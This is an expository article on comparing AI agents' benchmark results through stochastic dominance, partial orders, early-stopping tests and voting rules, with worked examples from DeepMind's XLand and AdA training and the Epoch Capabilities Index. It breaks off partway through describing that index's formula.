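Combining several measures into one score can hide how those measures vary together. For example, half of one model's answers might be both accurate and polite, and the other half neither. Half of a second model's answers might be accurate but impolite, and the other half polite but inaccurate. The two models have identical distributions on each measure separately, but a user who needs both qualities in the same answer gets them half the time from the first model and never from the second.

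*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends almost dominance to several measures at once. Responses with several scores have no single sorted order, so the method pairs one model's responses with the other's. The first model dominates if the responses can be paired so that it is at least as good on every measure in every pair. If no such pairing exists, the method finds the pairing with the smallest total shortfall and calculates a violation ratio from it.

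The more measures there are, the more slowly the error of such an estimate generally shrinks as responses are added. With nine measures, halving the error can take about 500 times as many responses. Rioux and colleagues avoid this by smoothing the matching problem, which makes the answer approximate but much easier to estimate. They tested the method on the same collection of responses from 12 models, this time with nine measures. Its ranking agreed with ChatGPT's scores more closely than did the rankings from two methods that first combined the measures. This is modest support, since ChatGPT's scores are only a stand-in for human judgement.

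### Deciding before an evaluation is complete

Full evaluations are expensive, so recent papers study when partial results are enough. *Cer-Eval* (2025) examines how much test data is needed to evaluate a language model. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) compares the average scores, not the percentile curves, of two agents partway through the same benchmark. Its procedure returns one of four results: the tested agent is better by a required amount, it is not, more tasks are needed, or there is no verdict because the budget has run out.

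The evaluator sets the rules in advance. Before any verdict, the completed tasks must include enough from each group, such as each software project or type of application. The procedure then bootstraps the differences between the agents' scores on the same tasks. Huang and Shen tested it by replaying finished evaluations as if they had stopped early. They counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if wrong verdicts were rare and no more than a quarter of comparisons stayed undecided.

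| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed to tell which agent scores higher |
|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 20% |
| tau-bench | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | not reached at 95% |

On the two SWE-bench sets, undecided comparisons were more of a problem than wrong verdicts. Even with 95% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, about 27% of comparisons remained undecided.

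The order of the tasks matters too. On tau-bench, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks first used about 12% of the full cost. But an evaluator forced to give a verdict at that point, and requiring a gain of five percentage points, wrongly rejected the better agent in four of five cases. The sample had only 12 comparisons in all. Huang and Shen also warn that an evaluator who checks a live evaluation repeatedly needs a stricter test, because each check adds another chance of a false verdict.

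Percentile curves need more caution than averages when an evaluation stops early. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studies whether tasks of medium difficulty are enough to preserve a leaderboard's ranking. Results on those tasks alone could not support a claim that one agent dominates another on the full benchmark, because they leave out the hardest tasks, where complete failures are most likely.

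An evaluator can sometimes rule out dominance early without any statistics. Suppose two agents have finished 80 of 100 tasks, and A has scored zero on 30 of them and B on 5. B can finish with at most 25 zeros, so A cannot dominate B. Confirming dominance early is much harder, because a few zeros on the last 20 tasks could undo it.

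## Choosing between agents when neither dominates

When two curves cross, someone may still have to choose between the agents. An evaluator can leave that choice to the user, or add assumptions about what matters so that the partial order ranks more pairs of agents.

### The undominated set

The most cautious option is to publish only the *undominated set*, the agents that no other agent in the comparison dominates. Over the full range, this set contains Steady, Failing and Narrow, but not Shallow. With the median cut-off, it contains only Steady and Failing.

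Over the full range, this assumes only that higher scores are better. Anyone who accepts this can find a best agent inside the set, because every agent outside it is dominated by one inside that they value at least as much. In the running example, each of the three agents is also the first choice for some requirement: Steady for a pass mark of 0.4, Failing for a pass mark of 0.7, and Narrow for a perfect score.

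But an undominated agent may not be anyone's first choice. Suppose one agent scores 0.5 on all ten tasks, a second scores 1 on six and 0 on four, and a third scores 1 on two, 0.5 on five and 0 on three. All three curves cross, so no agent dominates another. If a score of 0.5 is worth p, a score of 1 is worth q and a score of 0 is worth nothing, the agents are worth 10p, 6q and 5p + 2q. The third agent beats the first only if 2q is more than 5p, and beats the second only if 5p is more than 4q. Both would require 2q to be more than 4q, which is impossible, so an evaluator could safely drop the third agent.

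Publishing the set of undominated agents suits a benchmark whose readers have different needs. It is less helpful when few agents dominate others, since the set may then contain nearly every agent.

### Second-order dominance

*Second-order dominance* compares the running totals of each agent's scores, added from lowest to highest. One agent dominates another in this sense if its running total is never lower than the other's and is higher at some point.

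| Tasks added up | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Failing | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Narrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Shallow | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Steady still dominates Shallow, and now Steady and Failing both dominate Narrow. The other three pairs stay unranked. An agent's first running total is its minimum and its last is ten times its mean, so if one agent has the higher minimum and the other has the higher mean, neither dominates. Steady and Failing are unranked because Steady has the higher minimum and Failing has the higher mean.

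The added assumption is that returns never increase, so a gain at a low score is worth at least as much as an equal gain at a higher one. The simplest valuations of this kind count a score up to some cap and ignore the rest. With a cap of 0.5, for example, scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 count as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Over a finite list of scores, every other valuation with this property is a sum of capped valuations with non-negative weights, plus a constant, so it is enough to compare agents on the capped valuations.

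Suppose A's running totals are never below B's. For any cap, let k be the number of A's ten scores below it. A's capped total is the sum of its k lowest scores plus 10 − k times the cap. B's capped total is at most the sum of B's k lowest scores plus 10 − k times the cap, because a capped score never exceeds the original score or the cap. A's k lowest scores add up to at least as much as B's, so A's capped total is at least as high. If instead B's running total is higher at some position k, a cap at B's kth-lowest score gives B the higher capped total, by the same reasoning.

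Steady and Failing remain unranked because their order depends on the cap. With a cap of 0.5, Steady has the higher total (4.9 against 4.0), but with no cap, Failing does (7.0 against 6.5).

Second-order dominance suits someone buying an assistant for routine work, where a bad result does more harm than an excellent one does good, but not the mathematician who needs perfect results. Unlike ordinary dominance, it also depends on how the scores are scaled. Suppose a result is worth the cube of its score, so that a score of 0.5 is worth an eighth of a perfect one. Steady's results are then worth about 3.2 in total and Narrow's 4, so Steady no longer dominates Narrow.

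### Combining grades and measurements

Both tests so far need a single score for each task, but evaluators often have several measures, and some of them are only grades. A reviewer's 4 is better than a 3, but it may not be clear whether the step from 3 to 4 matters as much as the step from 1 to 2. *Robust Statistical Comparison of Random Variables with Locally Varying Scale of Measurement* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2023) develops a test for *generalised stochastic dominance*, which uses the size of differences where that size is meaningful and only the order elsewhere.

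Suppose each piece of software an agent writes is scored by the share of tests it passes and a grade from 1 to 5. The method considers every valuation that meets two conditions. First, a result that is at least as good on both measures must be worth at least as much. Second, one improvement must be worth at least as much as another if it gains at least as many percentage points in tests passed and its grade starts no higher and ends no lower than the other's. For example, going from 20% and grade 2 to 80% and grade 5 must be worth at least as much as going from 40% and grade 3 to 70% and grade 4. The conditions do not specify how many percentage points a grade is worth.

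One agent dominates another if its average worth is at least as high under all of these valuations and higher under at least one. Jansen's group calls the set of undominated agents a *front*.

If the only measure is a grade, this is ordinary dominance. If the only measure is numerical, it becomes the ranking by mean, because the second condition then makes equal gains equally valuable. A user averse to low scores would have to rescale the numbers first. Jansen and colleagues point out that the same general scheme yields second-order dominance if one instead considers all valuations with diminishing returns.

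In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the method to *decoding strategies*, the rules a language model uses to pick each next word or word fragment from the probabilities it has calculated. They took 50 openings from Wikipedia and news articles and collected six continuations of each: the original human text and five that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, wrote using different strategies. Two of the researchers graded all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The third measure was Q*Text, an automatic score that combines coherence, variety of wording and how predictable the text is.

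| Source of text | Average Q*Text | Average grade, first judge | Average grade, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Top-p sampling | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Top-k sampling | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Temperature sampling | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

The researchers tested whether human text belongs to the front. Their null hypothesis was that some strategy dominates it, and they rejected this at the 5% level after separate tests against all five strategies. In the sample, the averages alone show that no strategy dominates human text, because a dominant method must have at least as high an average on every measure and human text has the highest on all three. The averages also show that none of the three sampling methods dominates another, since their order by the judges' grades is the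 reverse of their order by Q*Text.

Garces Arias and colleagues stress that being on the front means only that human text is undominated, not that it is superior. The evidence is also fragile, because the result stays significant if one of the 50 openings comes from an unrepresentative source but not if two do. The judges were study authors, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 represents current systems poorly.

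### Worst score first, or a single percentile

A stronger assumption makes the order total. The *worst-first rule* compares two agents' lowest scores, then their second-lowest if those are equal, and so on until two scores differ, so only agents with identical curves tie. It ranks Steady first, followed by Shallow, Failing and Narrow.

This rule fixes the main fault of ranking by the minimum alone. If no agent can do a task, every agent has a minimum of zero, and the comparison moves on to the next-lowest score. The rule also agrees with dominance whenever one agent dominates the other. But it gives the lowest scores absolute priority. An agent that scores 0.01 on all ten tasks would rank above Failing, which scores at least 0.7 on eight of them. The rule suits systems in which one very bad result outweighs any number of good ones, but even then it relies on the part of the curve that is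 hardest to estimate.

A less extreme choice is to compare agents at one percentile. A buyer who wants to know what quality to expect on at least nine tasks in ten can look at the 10th percentile, which the XLand team also singled out. The dominant agent can never lose such a comparison, though it may tie. The choice of percentile matters a great deal, as does the choice between a percentile and the mean:

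| Agent | Mean | Minimum | Median | 70th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2nd (0.65) | 1st (0.4) | 2nd (0.6) | 3rd (0.7) |
| Failing | 1st (0.70) | joint 3rd (0) | 1st (0.8) | 2nd (0.9) |
| Narrow | 3rd (0.40) | joint 3rd (0) | 4th (0) | 1st (1) |
| Shallow | 4th (0.30) | 2nd (0.3) | 3rd (0.3) | 4th (0.3) |

Steady wins at the 10th and 20th percentiles, Failing from the 30th to the 60th, and Narrow at the 70th and 80th. Somebody who wanted a particular one of these agents to win could find a respectable-looking percentile for it, so an evaluator should choose the percentile before seeing the results. (Setting a limit on the violation ratio, as almost dominance does, raises the same problem.)

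### Voting by task

Voting methods don't need a common scale because they treat each task as a ballot that ranks the agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* uses rules designed for elections to combine these ballots. Its example is a pentathlon in which three agents, A, B and C, compete in events as different as archery and synchronised swimming.

| Number of events | First | Second | Third |
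|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | C | A |

C beats A in three of the five events and B in three. This makes C a *Condorcet winner*, an agent that beats each of the others in a majority of events. But *plurality voting*, which counts first places, gives A and C two each. The *Borda count*, which awards an agent one point for each rival it beats in each event, gives them six points each. C therefore wins outright under some rules and ties with A under others.

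Some rules always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one. Others guarantee that when two separate sets of tasks produce the same winner, the combined set does too. No rule that returns a definite result can guarantee both. The paper favours *maximal lotteries*, which can guarantee both because they return probabilities. A maximal lottery gives each agent a probability, chosen so that an agent drawn with these probabilities wins, on average, at least as many tasks as it loses against any rival. If three agents beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, as in rock, paper, scissors, each gets a probability of one third.

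The choice of rule may matter little in practice. The paper applied nine rules to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, and all nine put Rainbow first. Only A3C changed its place relative to the others. It came second under plurality, because it won many games outright, and fifth under Borda. The rules agreed this closely even though no two games put the eight programs in the same order.

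The Kemeny–Young rule picks the ranking that reverses the fewest pairs on the ballots, but the number of possible rankings soon becomes unmanageable, reaching about 21 trillion for sixteen agents. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) approximates this ranking by giving each agent a numerical rating. It replaces the count of reversed pairs with a smooth function of the ratings, which a computer can reduce step by step. If there is a Condorcet winner, the ratings that minimize this function rank it first. Elo, the chess rating system, lacks this guarantee. In the pentathlon, it rates A and C equally because each wins six of its ten head-to-head results. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses Soft Condorcet Optimization to combine rankings from 19 games that it had held back for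 testing.

In the 2026 paper on active evaluation by Lanctot and colleagues, an algorithm chooses which tasks to run as it builds the ranking. In each round, it picks a task and two agents, gets their scores and updates the ranking. Elo reduced errors reliably despite its theoretical faults. The soft Condorcet method did about as well as Elo on synthetic data and significantly better on real Atari results.

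Voting methods have a serious drawback for anyone who accepts dominance: they can reverse it.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Sorted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |

A's sorted scores are 0.1 higher than B's at every position, so A dominates. But B scores higher on two of the three tasks, so B wins the vote. Voting ignores the size of each win, so B's two leads of 0.2 count for more than A's single lead of 0.7. If the scores are on a common scale, voting discards useful information. If one task is scored in seconds and another in points, the dominance is meaningless and voting is the better choice.

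The four invented agents show no such conflict. Sorting their scores hides which results belong to the same task, but however the results are paired, Failing beats Steady and Shallow head to head and at worst draws with Narrow. Steady beats Shallow and Narrow, and Shallow beats Narrow. Apart from the possible draw, this order matches the ranking by median.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can have a certain set of attractive properties. If tasks are the voters, and there are at least two tasks and three agents, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

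- It accepts every possible combination of task rankings.
- It always returns a complete and consistent ranking of the agents, possibly with ties.
- If one agent beats another on every task, the result ranks it higher.
- The order of two agents depends only on how each task orders those two.
- No single task always decides the result.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how familiar methods fail. Their voters are measures of quality rather than tasks, but the logic is the same. On the formal logic questions of MMLU, three older language models finished in these orders:

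| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produces a cycle. Gordienko's team found such cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles but breaks the fourth condition. On the world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 in a field of 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Additions like this reversed the order of a pair of models in 44 subjects.

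Several methods avoid the theorem's result. Task-by-task dominance meets every condition except completeness, since it leaves some pairs of agents unranked. Averaging scores falls outside the theorem, which covers only rules based on rankings alone, but it requires a common scale. If each task's scores are normalised by the best score in the field, a new agent can change the scale and reverse the order of two others, much as Llama 2 did.

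Another option is to drop the first condition, because real results are seldom as disorderly as the theorem allows. For example, majority voting with an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle if the models can be ordered, say from small to large, so that each measure is best at one point and gets steadily worse on either side. Gordienko and colleagues tested many selections of models and measures on MMLU. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Rankings are thus easiest to combine when the measures nearly agree, although combining them is also least useful then.

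If majority voting produces a cycle, they recommend checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full field. So voting, like dominance, may leave a set of candidates instead of a winner.

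### Whether to insist on a full ranking

The best argument for a full ranking is that people have to choose. A company usually deploys one assistant, and a training process has to decide which version of an agent to keep. If an evaluator declines to choose between Steady and Failing, the buyer may ignore the test results and go by price or reputation. Lanctot and colleagues accordingly treat finding the best agent or a full ranking as the ultimate goal of evaluation, and measure their methods' error against a true ranking that they assume exists.

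But a user choosing one agent for one purpose doesn't need an order that everyone shares. The clinic worried about wrong doses and the programmer whose tests catch every failure can each choose without agreeing on whether Steady is better than Failing.

Critics mainly object that a full ranking hides whose priorities produced it. Garces Arias and colleagues give the example of a text score that counts coherence for 50%, diversity for 30% and human ratings for 20%, and ask who decides those weights. *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 150 biomedical image analysis competitions. Organisers justified their choice of scores in only 23% of them and reported how they calculated the ranks in only 36%. The review found at least ten ways of turning several scores into a rank.

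Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, show that the weights can decide the outcome. They studied votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and grouped them by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the language groups of two randomly drawn voters favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time. An ordinary maximal lottery over all the votes chose a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers instead maximised the win rate in the least satisfied language group, they got a mix of four models. A leaderboard that pools all the votes gives most weight to the languages its visitors use most.

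This objection is strong against a ranking whose rule nobody has explained, but weaker against one with a stated rule and published scores, because readers can recalculate it. Single-number capability indices can meet that standard too. A sensible division of labour is for the evaluator to publish the curves and the undominated set, and for each user to apply a rule that fits their own work. For example, a user with a pass mark can read from the curves how many tasks each agent finishes, without needing anyone else's weights.

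Even with a partial order, the choice of tasks, normalisers and cut-off can determine whether an agent is undominated, so that choice needs explaining as much as the weights in an average do.

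## Training agents by dominance in DeepMind's XLand

Stooke and colleagues used dominance during training as well as in evaluation. They trained several agents side by side and occasionally replaced one with a copy of another that dominated it. The dominance order affected which agents they kept, but no agent learned from it directly.

### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand world is a walled landscape with floors at several heights, ramps between them, and movable cubes, pyramids, spheres and slabs. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts. Up to three players can carry objects, and each has one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other makes an object or another player vanish for three seconds and then reappear at its starting position.

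Each player in a game has a goal built from simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or staying out of an opponent's sight. The agent receives a small first-person image and a description of its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own reward. It therefore has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

Co-players can change what a task requires. Suppose the goal is to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. If a co-player takes the purple one, the agent should fetch the yellow one. If the co-player attacks on sight, the agent may first have to hide or strike back.

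### Three nested loops

The training process consists of three loops, which operate over seconds, hours and days.

The innermost loop is reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, and its neural network changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This loop maximises the agent's expected reward, averaged over its current training tasks.

The middle loop selects those tasks. Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn much from. For each candidate task, the system runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that acts at random. It accepts the task if the results pass three tests:

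1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so it has not already mastered the task.
2. The agent usually beats the control policy by some margin, so the task is within its reach.
3. The control policy does badly, so random actions are not enough.

Each test has adjustable thresholds. For example, a test might reject a task if the agent scores more than 450 of the 900 possible points in any of its ten episodes. Since a threshold that helps a beginner may hold back a better agent, the team adjusted the thresholds by *population-based training*. Several agents train in parallel with different settings, and copies of the more successful agents replace the less successful ones.

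The outermost loop produced successive generations of agents. At the end of each generation, the team chose the best agent as a teacher for a new population. For their first 4 billion steps, the new agents learned partly by imitating the teacher, except when they were already earning reward. The teacher also joined the pool of co-players, so later generations faced stronger opponents.

The first two of the five generations used a training objective called *self reward-play*, which rewards an agent for reaching its goal and then for undoing it. For example, an agent that has put a cube on the red floor must next take it off. This encourages exploration but does not teach an agent to keep a goal satisfied. Replacement in these generations depended on average participation. From the third generation on, agents trained on ordinary reward, and replacement depended on dominance.

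### When one agent replaces another

The system makes no replacements during the first 500 million steps. After that, it checks the population every 100 million steps. Agent A may replace agent B if three conditions hold:

- No agent has replaced B in the last 250 million steps.
- A's normalised scores on the validation tasks are at least as high as B's at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.
- The sum of A's three scores is more than 1% higher than the sum of B's.

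If several pairs qualify, the system chooses the pair with the largest ratio between the two sums. It then replaces B with a copy of A that has the same network weights, settings and current training tasks. Each adjustable setting in the copy has a 50% chance of a small random change, such as raising or lowering the learning rate by a factor of 1.2. The copy therefore starts by playing exactly like A but may learn differently.

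Suppose a population consists of three of the invented agents:

| Agent | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | 50th percentile | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Shallow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Failing | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Steady can replace Shallow because it is better at all three percentiles. Failing has the lowest sum, but it also has the highest median, so neither of the others can replace it. A rule that used only the sum would remove Failing first.

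This training rule checks only three percentiles and allows ties at two of them, so it is looser than the team's definition of dominance, which compares 51 percentiles. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) gives an even stricter standard, under which a better agent must be ahead at every percentile.

The rule also ignores scores below the 10th percentile. If agent A fails completely on 9% of tasks and agent B on only 1%, A can still replace B by being clearly ahead at the three percentiles the rule compares. This conflicts with the team's first aim for a general agent. By the time the team adopted the rule, its best agent already scored above zero on 91% of the test tasks, and its score at the 10th percentile was 0.23. Raising all its zeros to 0.2 would therefore not have changed any of the three percentiles.

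### What happens to incomparable agents

If each of two agents does better than the other at one or more of the three percentiles, neither can replace the other. Both continue training with their own weights, tasks and settings, and the system compares them again at the next check. A third agent may still replace either of them if it is at least as good at all three percentiles.

Leaving such pairs alone preserves variety. Failing's settings might be better for learning difficult tasks, and its weaknesses might disappear with more training. A rule that always picked a winner could discard those settings too early.

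The disadvantage is that selection may be slow. If the comparisons at the three percentiles were independent coin tosses, one agent would lead at all three in a quarter of pairs, or about seven of the 28 pairs in a population of eight. With 51 independent comparisons, almost no pair would have an agent that led at all of them. In practice, neighbouring percentiles tend to rise and fall together, so there would be more such pairs than this suggests. But checking only three percentiles still makes replacements more frequent than checking 51.

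### Results on held-out tasks

Stooke and colleagues measured progress on the fixed test set.

| Best agent after | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

According to DeepMind, each fifth-generation agent trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. The biggest improvement was at the 10th percentile, partly because the second-generation agents had trained to reach goals and then undo them, which produces high participation but low scores.

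A score can exceed 100% because the test normalisers come from a fixed pool of older agents. If the best mixture of those agents guarantees 50 points on a goal and the new agent guarantees 56, the new agent's score is 112%. The median therefore compares the agent with its predecessors, not with perfect play. The final agent's scores were higher on more competitive games, perhaps partly because the older agents were weak at them.

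The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent averaged 585 points on these. An agent can collect at most 900 points in an episode, so this is at least 65% of the best possible average.

The agent failed completely on some of the handwritten tasks, even though they were possible. In some, it had to build a ramp across a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. Its training worlds had contained no inescapable pits. It also failed when it had to build several ramps or lead a co-player that was following it onto a particular floor. After 30 minutes of further training on a version of the last task, it succeeded consistently.

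These failures qualify the result that the agent scored zero only on impossible test tasks. That result covers one sample of generated tasks, and even a small change to the worlds could cause the agent to score zero on others.

### Removing parts of the training process

The team tested which parts of the process mattered by running *ablations*, experiments that remove a component and measure how much performance drops. The full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps, which is early in training. Removing either task selection or self reward-play reduced this substantially, and when both were removed the agents learned nothing useful.

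A second set of ablations used conditions like those of the third generation, with 20 billion steps per agent. The measure was the normalised score at the 10th percentile:

- Replacing population-based training with eight agents on different fixed settings reduced the best agent's score by about 20%.
- Also replacing the network's *goal-attention module*, which estimates the value of each way of satisfying a goal, reduced it by about another 30%.
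- Removing task selection while keeping everything else reduced it by about 65%.

Starting a new generation also helped. The team kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, and the fifth did better for the same amount of additional training.

Removing population-based training removed the dominance rule, but it also stopped the agents from copying each other's weights and tasks, and their settings stopped changing. Any of these changes could explain the 20% loss, so it shouldn't be attributed to the lack of a dominance rule. A population that chose its replacements by average score might have done just as well as one that used dominance.

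The improvement between generations doesn't establish that the dominance criterion helped, because the agents also switched from self reward-play to ordinary reward when dominance replaced participation as the criterion. Stooke and colleagues credit that switch for the third generation's quick improvement.

The existing ablations are good evidence for task selection and some evidence for population-based training, but they don't show that dominance is a better criterion than an average. A direct test would start several populations from the same teacher and change only the replacement rule, using dominance, the average score or the 10th percentile alone. Each rule would need several populations, because random changes to the settings could make one population do better than another by chance. The comparison should also cover the whole curve, since judging the rules by the 10th percentile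 would favour those that select for it.

### Choosing a single best agent

The team needed one teacher at the end of each generation, but a partial order may leave several undominated candidates, so they used a single metric to choose. In the first two generations, they chose the agent with the highest participation, and in later generations, the one with the highest score at the 10th percentile.

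Both choices suit the aim of avoiding failures, but they leave out most of the curve. Participation is the same for Steady and Shallow, since both score above zero on every task. The 10th percentile ranks Steady first and Shallow second, and would still rank Shallow above Failing if Failing had perfect scores on its other eight tasks.

The replacement rule also uses a single number, the sum of the three scores, to choose between replacements that pass the dominance check. A gain of 0.1 at the 10th percentile therefore counts the same as a gain of 0.1 at the median. This is a milder use of a single number, because a high sum can't permit a replacement that the partial order rules out.

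### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) continued DeepMind's XLand work with an agent called AdA. The researchers added rules that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear. The agent often cannot see these rules and has to discover them by experiment. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at the same task and keeps its memory between trials.

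AdA's training still used automatic task selection and a teacher, but not population-based training, so it had no step at which a dominant agent replaced another. A broadly capable XLand agent therefore doesn't require such a step, although AdA's network and tasks differed too much from the 2021 ones for a fair comparison of the two methods.

Bauer and colleagues still reported percentiles, usually the median, the 20th percentile or both. They first divided each score by the best result of a version of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. They preferred a low percentile to an average because it measures how widely an agent succeeds.

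| AdA on the single-player test tasks | First trial | 13th trial |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the 20th percentile | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |

On the first trial, AdA scored above zero on 88% of tasks but did very badly on many of them, so complete failures alone don't explain its low 20th percentile. Larger networks improved the median and the 20th percentile, and helped most at the lower percentiles.

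The preprint of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also describes a partial order that compares agents across different numbers of trials. The team calculated each agent's median score on handwritten tasks with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials. One agent ranked above another if its median was never lower and was higher for at least one number of trials. An agent that starts well and an agent that learns quickly could therefore be incomparable. But the order used only medians, so complete failures on up to nearly half of the tasks might not affect an agent's ranking.

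To choose training settings, the team converted this order into a single number by Nash averaging, with numbers of trials in place of tasks. They state that two agents tie under this method if neither dominates the other, but this is not always true. Suppose agent P has a median of 0.6 with either one trial or thirteen, while Q has 0 with one and 0.8 with thirteen, so neither dominates. In the game behind Nash averaging, the first player does best by always choosing P, which guarantees 0.6. The second player can hold the average to 0.6 with any mix that gives the single trial at least a quarter of the weight. Nash averaging uses the most even of these mixes, half and half, which gives P an average of 0.6 and Q an average of 0.4.

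Some later research on general agents also uses total orders, such as the voting method in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*.

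## Tracking AI progress with a partial order

Accounts of AI progress usually give each new model a number and plot it against the release date. With a partial order, the report on a new agent is a list of comparisons with earlier agents. Suppose Steady, Failing, Narrow and Shallow are the only agents so far, and two developers each release a new one, Upgrade and Trade-off. The table treats each release on its own:

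| | Upgrade | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted scores | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, then 0.9 seven times |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dominates | Steady, Failing, Shallow | none |
| Incomparable with | Narrow | all four |
| Undominated set after release | Upgrade, Narrow | Trade-off, Steady, Failing, Narrow |

Either release raises the best average from 0.70 to 0.80, so a graph of averages would show the same progress for both. But only Upgrade is at least as good as Steady and Failing at every percentile. Replacing Steady with Trade-off lowers the worst score from 0.4 to 0.2, and replacing Failing with Trade-off loses Failing's two perfect results.

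The undominated set had three members before the release. Upgrade dominates two of them, which removes them from the set, while Trade-off dominates none. If most releases resemble Upgrade, the set stays small and its members are recent. If most resemble Trade-off, the set grows and old agents stay in it, so some users may have good reason not to switch. The size of the set also depends on how many agents the evaluator has tested and how noisy the scores are, so it helps to report the members' release dates along with its size.

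### A procedure for reporting a release

An evaluator who wants to make such reports for several years could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the tasks, their weights and the scoring rules, and keep some tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them.
2. Fix the normalisers at the best known scores when the series starts. Later agents may score above 1.
3. Give every agent the same limits on money and time, and run each task several times.
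4. Publish the full percentile curves with their margins of error, and the score on every task.
5. Count the earlier agents that the new one dominates, ties with, is incomparable with or is dominated by. For each incomparable agent, list the percentiles at which the new one is lower.
6. Update the undominated set.

The last step only requires comparing the new agent with the current members of the set. If an agent outside the set dominated the new agent, some member would dominate that outside agent and therefore the new agent too. Any member that the new agent dominates is then removed from the set.

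The normalisers stay fixed, as they did for XLand's test tasks, because updating them with every new record could change the ranking of two old agents even if neither had been run again. When the tasks need replacing, the evaluator can start a second series and run the current undominated agents on it, so that the two series overlap.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, the institute reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra.

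The method comes from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams still need comparable marks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

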